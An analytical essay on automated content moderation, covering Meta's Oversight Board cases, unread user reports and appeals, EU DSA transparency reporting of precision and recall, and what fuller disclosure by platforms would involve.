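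The Board also thought the delay was unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. This argument is less convincing, because Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But those restrictions only stopped him from livestreaming, which is an odd penalty for someone whose violations were ordinary posts. Instagram had no temporary suspension between the livestreaming restriction and a permanent ban.

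More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation material they had never posted. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments do not show how often bans are wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, also reports that AI deletes accounts by mistake and that appeals often go to more AI.

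The Board says an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and to learn what part automation played, and it wants platforms to prioritise human review "in edge cases".

The weakness of that last suggestion is that software would probably decide which cases are on the edge. The software that removed the video from Al-Shifa hospital did so with high confidence, so the mistake would not have looked like an edge case. A platform could instead choose cases by their consequences and have a person review every appeal against a permanent ban. It could also send a person any appeal that includes a new fact.

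Meta welcomed the ruling and said it would review the recommendations and respond later, according to AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). The Board treated the case as a pilot and issued principles instead of formal recommendations, so Meta is under little pressure to change anything yet. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* points out that this leaves it unclear whether Meta plans substantial changes.

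Meta's replies about auto-closing have been general. In March 2024, Meta said it had improved its technology to prioritise human review of appeals "where necessary". Four months later, the Board raised its concern about reports of sexual deepfakes being closed unread. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated in September, discusses new reporting categories and whether trusted friends could report on a victim's behalf. It does not explain why no one reviewed the reports, but the Board had not asked about that in its recommendations.

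### Who should get a hearing

Reading every report would also do harm, because reviewers would have less time for other posts. Suppose the invented platform's reviewers had to read 1,800 reports a day that software now closes, and 5% of these concerned real violations. They would find 90 violations, but miss about 270 among the posts they would otherwise have checked. Software is also faster, which matters when a post is spreading. In a critical account of automated moderation, EFF accepts that it can spare people from looking at horrific material, but adds that the people who train the models may have to look at similar material.

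This argument is strong for first reports, but weaker for appeals. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms under the EU's rules. If each took three minutes, reading them all would take about 8 million hours, or roughly 5,000 people working full time for a year. Many companies would share that work over several years, and Meta alone had around 15,000 reviewers in 2021. The largest companies could probably afford to have a person read every appeal, although more people might appeal if they knew someone would read what they wrote, and staff for smaller languages would be hard to find.

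Users' best argument is that they may know something the software can't detect. EFF wants users to be able to add context to their appeals and human moderators to decide those appeals promptly. SMEX asks Meta to notify users of every decision against their account and to invest in more moderators and more accurate software.

The person who complained about the AI-generated video knew that the woman was real and had not consented to the video. But Meta does not rely on such claims from most third parties, because it can't verify them at scale and false ones could lead it to remove images that adults had shared willingly. When Meta's specialists finally looked at the video, they left it up and restricted it to adults. An earlier human review would therefore have made little difference unless Meta had also changed its rule.

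EFF also cites the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that allow automated removals and suspensions only when a company has "sufficiently high confidence" in their quality and accuracy. The same test would suit automatically closed reports, and a company could meet it only by having people check a random sample of them.

Moderators complain instead that employers may judge them on results they can't control. Suppose two equally good reviewers are each right about 98% of clear posts and 80% of borderline ones. If nine in ten of the first reviewer's posts are clear but only half of the second's are, they will score about 96% and 89%, a difference that comes entirely from the software that filled their queues.

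Meta has told the Oversight Board that it has launched a first version of a system to measure "enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness", but it has not yet shared the data. Such a system would be fair to reviewers only if it compared their verdicts on similar posts and counted unread reports as failures of the queue rather than of the reviewers.

### What "a human is involved" can mean

In every moderation system, people write the rules, train the models and check samples. On the invented platform, reviewers also confirmed 3,000 of the 7,000 removals. None of this helped the people who reported the 1,000 flagged violations that reviewers never reached.

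A claim of human review means more if it is about a particular case. Someone must have opened the report before the platform closed it, read the user's explanation, and had the time and authority to overrule the software. A quick click to confirm the software's verdict might technically satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions, but it would add very little, because a single wrong AI suggestion can easily mislead people, as it did in the experiment with German law.

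A platform can test whether its reviewers correct the software's mistakes. It could take 50 appeals in which specialists agree that the software was wrong, mix them into the normal queue and count how many the reviewers overturn. If they overturn only 20, most of the software's mistakes stand even when a person reviews the appeal. The test would have to include some mistakes that the software made with high confidence, since a queue of uncertain cases would leave those out.

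Even a careful human decision may cover less than it seems to. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a case about an Instagram account whose only content was a profile picture showing Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta permanently disabled the account.

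A person clearly judged the picture, but the announcement doesn't specify whether that person also chose the ban or the verdict triggered it automatically. If it was automatic, the ban was decided by the people who had attached that penalty to that verdict, probably long before anyone reported the account.

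## What would have to be disclosed

Large platforms publish a lot about what they remove and much less about the reports and posts that no person looked at. Most of their figures are accurate but don't measure what went unreviewed.

### Under 0.1% of content, or one removal in ten

In December 2025, Meta gave a global estimate of its wrongful removals for the first time. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Meta also said that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake.

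On the invented platform, software wrongly removes 200 posts a day, which is 0.02% of the million posts published but 5% of the 4,000 automatic removals. The first percentage is the chance that any given post will be wrongly removed, and the second is the chance that an automatic removal is wrong. The second matters more to someone who has just lost a post.

Wrongful removals stay a small share of all content almost regardless of how badly moderation works. The invented platform could remove 900 posts a day, all by mistake, and truthfully say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. If users published another million harmless posts, the percentage would halve even if the software did not improve. In late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. On the invented platform, doubling wrongful removals would bring them to only 0.04% of posts.

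The number of mistakes is easier to interpret. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together, that is more than 570,000 a day.

For the first half of 2026, Meta puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to leaked documents cited by EFF, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, a problem that a global average could easily hide.

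Precision also leaves out violations that stayed up and reports that nobody read.

### What counts can and cannot answer

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy separates operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics, such as removals and appeals, count what a system did. Precision, recall and prevalence are evaluation metrics, which require people to judge whether the system was right.

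In late 2024, the number of posts Meta acted on for nudity roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more nudity, the software might have become better at finding it, or the software might have been removing more harmless pictures. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so wrongful removals probably rose. The counts can't show by how much, because many people never appeal.

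A fall in removals is just as hard to interpret. Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish government publication, cites a finding that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changes to its policies and approach. The count was enough to show the cut, but someone would have to sample both wrongful removals and violations left up to find out whether users gained more from fewer of the former than they lost from the latter.

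In 2019, outside experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall. Davy says the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures, although it already used them internally. Ambiguous cases make the figures less certain, but a platform can address this by also publishing how often its labellers disagree. Meta now publishes precision, so the difficulty could evidently be overcome.

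### Europe's standard form

Since July 2025, platforms in the EU have had to collect their figures for a common form, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out. The largest platforms fill it in every six months and publish it within two months. Among other things, they have to give:

- the number of legal notices they received, and how many of these software processed alone
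- the number of restrictions they imposed, and how many of these software decided alone
- the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, by language
- the number of moderators who can work in each official EU language
- a measure of how much illegal or rule-breaking content users saw.

The count of notices processed by software alone comes closest to showing how many reports no person saw, but it covers only legal notices, not ordinary reports that a post breaks the platform's rules. The instructions also don't define whether a notice counts as "processed" by software if the software closed it because time ran out. For appeals, the form includes the number, the outcomes and the median time to a decision, but not how many appeals a person read.

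A company can answer the question simply. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, says of its legal notices for the second half of 2025: "To date, we have not used automated means for these reports."

The form's waiting times can make a slow platform look fast, because a company may leave out notices it decided not to act on. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 notices. It removes posts in response to 200 of them, with a median time of 6 hours, and closes the other 800 without acting after 48 hours. It can report a median of 6 hours, although four in five notices took 48 hours.

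### Five platforms' accuracy figures

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first standardised reports from eight large social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. These are five of the platforms' overall figures for automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
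| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. When violations are rare, it barely measures how well software catches them. Software that removed nothing from the invented platform would be 99% accurate. Facebook can therefore report an accuracy that rounds to 100% while its software misses almost half of the violations.

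YouTube's reported recall would mean that its software catches about one violation in 670. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. A gap that wide suggests that the company counted different things for the two figures, as well as that the software works better on advertisements.

The Commission's wording allows this. It asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations that software did not remove. On the invented platform, software removes 3,800 violations, which is 38% of the 10,000 that exist or 56% of the 6,800 that the platform knows about. A company could defend either figure, and the second doesn't require sampling unreviewed posts.

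Facebook's 52% and X's 98.7% may therefore measure different things. Facebook may have looked harder for what it missed, so the figures do not show that X's software is better.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown at all.

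### Moderators by language

The staffing figures count moderators once for each language they are proficient in, so someone who speaks German, French and English appears three times, though only once in the total. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, but only 4% worked exclusively in it. X reported more English speakers than moderators. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language and did not explain what they do.

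Such figures can show that a language has no moderators, but not how long reports in a given language wait, because a moderator who speaks Maltese may spend nearly all day on English posts.

Company reports do show that companies are cutting moderation staff. Meta's moderators in the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two most recent reports, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in that half-year, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals. If its software was as precise as in the previous six months, more than 2 million removals were mistakes.

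Cutting moderators does not necessarily leave more reports unread, because software may have taken over their work or users may have filed fewer reports. Readers could check this if the companies published how many reports went unopened before and after the cuts.

### The database of reasons

When a platform restricts a post in the EU, it has to give the author a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. The eight platforms in the study by Trujillo and colleagues sent 630 million of these statements in the second half of 2025. The database and the half-yearly reports cover the same decisions, so the totals should roughly match.

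The reports from Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest roughly match the database on actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on users' content, but the database contains 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions on legal notices, but the database contains almost 1.76 million.

The two records also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it usually acted on the same day the user posted. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two records. The database is therefore unreliable for counting decisions that no person made.

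It can also be late. The law requires platforms to send statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

The main problem is that the database leaves out reports that software closes without restricting the post. A platform adds an entry only when it restricts something, so even if every entry were present and correct, the database would omit the 1,800 reports that software closes each day on the invented platform.

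### Audits and access for researchers

The largest platforms in the EU must also pay for independent audits of whether they follow the law. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists audit reports for Facebook and Instagram, along with the company's responses to the auditors' recommendations. Davy finds that the first audits of platforms' risk management barely discuss how to measure whether moderation works.

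Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits of automated moderation on four principles: independence, access, publicity and resources. For a review queue, this would mean that auditors draw their own random sample of unreviewed posts and closed reports instead of accepting the company's. Confirming only that the company has a sampling procedure would not show them what the procedure missed. They would also need the software settings in force at the time and people who read each language.

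EU law gives researchers two kinds of access. One covers public data, which Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes as what users can already see on the platform, such as the number of likes and comments on a post. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

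Public data would let researchers sample posts that are still up and estimate how many violations the platform missed, much as the Bluesky study did. It would not include removed posts, user reports or waiting times. Even posts that are still up can be hard to collect. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) describe "audit blind-spots" at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta caused by limits on the platforms' APIs, the interfaces through which outside software requests data.

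The other route lets researchers vetted by regulators apply for internal data. Davy says that this system is now running, but that it will take time to see what researchers can learn from it. This route is more promising for studying queues because a researcher could ask for a sample of reports that software closed.

### A disclosure that would be enough

Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that moderation at this scale will always involve mistakes, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. To discuss these questions, the public needs estimates of wrongful removals and missed violations. People who report content also need to know what happened to their reports.

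The table fills in such a disclosure for an average day on the invented platform, with an assumed 3,000 user reports and 400 appeals. The samples are for a whole month, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| What the platform discloses | Question it answers | Entry for an average day | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at each stage | How much do people check? | 1,000,000 published; 4,000 removed by software; 20,000 queued, of which 10,000 reviewed; 976,000 left alone | Public |
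| Reports by outcome | How many did no person read? | 900 opened; 300 merged with an opened report; 1,800 closed unopened | Public |
| Appeals by outcome | Does a person hear appeals? | 250 read; 150 closed by software; 60 successful | Public |
| Waiting times | How long do people wait, and how many wait for nothing? | Half of opened reports within 3 hours, nine in ten within 30; 60% of all reports never opened | Public |
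| Wrongful automatic removals | How often is software wrong when it removes a post? | 200 (120–300), from 400 sampled removals | Public |
| Violations still up | How much does the platform miss? | 3,300 (1,600–6,000), from 3,000 sampled posts | Public |
| Violations in closed reports | Is the closing rule safe? | 90 (45–160), from 200 sampled reports | Public |
| Ranking factors and changes | Why do some posts wait? | Future views and severity; threats count for more since 3 March | Public |
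| Exact weights, thresholds and model versions | Can an outsider check the figures? | Severity of threats raised from 10 to 14; removal at 0.95 | Auditors |
| Individual records | Why did this report go unread? | Scores, place in the queue and reason for closing | Auditors and vetted researchers |
| Outcome of one report | Did anyone read mine? | "Software closed your report after 48 hours. Nobody opened it." | The user |

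A platform should publish outcome totals that add up to the total number of reports, as the three kinds of outcome here add up to 3,000. Otherwise it could leave out a large group, such as merged reports. A duplicate should be counted with the report that software attached it to. If nobody opened the first report, nobody opened the duplicate either, as happened with the Polish post about transgender people.

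The platform would also need to split the figures by language and violation type. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 reports are in the main language and 300 are in a smaller one. If software closes 1,530 of the first group and 270 of the second, it closes 57% of the reports in the main language and 90% of those in the smaller one, a difference that the overall figure of 60% doesn't show.

A platform that publishes sampled estimates would need to explain which posts it could have drawn, who judged them, and what those people could see. Meta already explains some of this, saying that it uses several languages in its samples for precision and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. Readers would also need the sample size and the confidence interval, neither of which appears beside the headline figure of around 91%.

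When a platform changes its definitions or labelling, it should also relabel an old sample and publish both results.

The user's entry leaves out the classifier's score. A message that a post scored 0.42 would mean little to the person who reported it and would help people test what they could get away with.

### Would openness help people evade the rules?

Disclosing some details would help spammers evade removal. If they know that software removes posts at a score of 0.95 and can guess how the classifier works, they can reword a post until it scores 0.94. A list of the phrases that trigger removal would be even more useful to them. Meta gave a similar reason for keeping the detailed criteria for cross-check secret.

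The objection that disclosure helps people evade moderation is much weaker against totals and error rates. A spammer learns very little from knowing that software wrongly removed about 200 posts yesterday. The general ranking factors are hardly secret, since Meta has already published its own. The public therefore knows roughly which reports wait, but not how many of them are never opened.

The breakdown by language is the hardest case. If a platform publishes that software closes 90% of reports in one language without anyone opening them, abusers learn where few people are watching. Auditors could see the figure at once and the public six months later, which helps if the company uses the delay to hire reviewers. If the share is still 90% by then, continued secrecy mainly protects the company, because people who report in that language have probably noticed that their reports achieve nothing.

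Privacy is a serious objection to releasing individual records, but vetted researchers could work with them on a secure system and take away only totals. The public tables carry a smaller risk. If a table showed two reports of intimate images in a language with few speakers, local people might guess who they were about, so the platform should merge categories with very small counts into broader ones.

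### What it would cost

The counts should take little extra work, because the software already has to track each report in order to route or close it. People have to review the samples, and the 3,000 posts, 400 removals and 200 closed reports in the table come to 3,600 reviews a month, or 120 a day. That is 1.2% of the invented platform's reviewing time, and using it for samples would leave up about 18 violations a day that reviewers would otherwise have caught.

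Doing the same for each of 24 languages every month would take 29% of reviewing time, which is too much. Spreading the samples over six months would reduce that to about 5%. A small platform might still be unable to spare that much time, and could reasonably publish counts every six months and sample only its main languages.

Publishing figures can also distort the work they measure. If newspapers compare the share of reports that nobody opened, a manager could tell reviewers to open every report for two seconds. The sample of closed reports should therefore include some that a reviewer opened and rejected, to check whether hurried reviewers miss as many violations as the closing rule did.

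The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* argues that most of the laws being considered for platforms' algorithms would do more harm than good. EFF wants companies to be open about automation and to audit it for bias, but it also asks policymakers not to dictate technical and design choices. A disclosure rule fits that request better than a ranking rule because it lets a company rank threats above spam, or spam above threats, as long as the company discloses the order and publishes the results.

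### Comparisons between platforms

Thompson (2026) argues in the *Journal of Corporation Law* that a uniform reporting standard would give similar platforms fair benchmarks and calm political arguments by showing that companies make most moderation decisions in good faith. The case for benchmarks is good, but nobody can know in advance what the figures will show. Error rates are also a weak measure of good faith, since an honest company can have a poor classifier.

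The EU's experience so far shows that a common form does not by itself make figures comparable. A dashboard by Maynard combines the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025, which would have taken much more work when each company used its own format. But it treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, and it leaves out the companies' notes on how they calculated their figures. Someone who compares recall on the dashboard will see a far lower figure for Facebook than for X, with no warning that the two may have used different definitions.

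If Meta looks worse in such comparisons because it searched for missed violations, it has a reason to search less next time. The Commission could reduce this problem by defining recall as the share of all violations that a company catches, with missed violations estimated from a random sample of unreviewed posts. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend automatic checks before publication, which would catch errors such as X's count of English speakers. Software can't check whether a recall figure is true, so auditors would still have to do that.

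Until the definitions improve, it is safer to compare a platform with its own earlier figures than with another company's.

Secrecy can also mislead people. Davy writes that leaked documents showed Meta had estimated that about 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta complained that the leak gave a selective view. It could better address that problem by regularly publishing such estimates and the method behind them.

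### Communities that show what they filter

Some communities let people inspect the filtered content itself. On Wikipedia, volunteers write edit filters, rules that check a change to an article before it is saved. A filter can block the change, warn the editor or just record the match. A public log lists most matches, including blocked edits, and editors who think a filter was wrong can ask other volunteers to review it.

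Because ordinary edits are public too, an outsider can check Wikipedia's filters for both kinds of mistake by looking for harmless edits in the filter log and for vandalism in a random sample of edits that no filter caught. But Wikipedia keeps some filters private, mainly those aimed at persistent abusers who would read the rules and work around them. Only trusted volunteers can see those filters' details, much as auditors would see a platform's thresholds.

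Reddit gives the moderators of each community a log of removals, including those made by software, but ordinary users can't see it unless the moderators publish it. Wei and colleagues therefore had to estimate recall from incomplete public records. A full log would have given them the removals and the reasons, but they would still have needed people to judge the comments that stayed up.

LessWrong, a discussion forum, screens first contributions from new users and publishes a list of the posts and comments that its moderators reject, often with a reason. This lets readers judge whether the moderators are too strict. But it also means a newcomer's rejected first attempt stays public, which could discourage some people from posting.

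A public list of rejected posts works for a forum where most of them are merely weak or off topic. An equivalent list on Instagram would republish the threats and sexual images that the company had removed. A large platform could instead show a random sample of its removals to vetted researchers and publish only examples that expose nobody.
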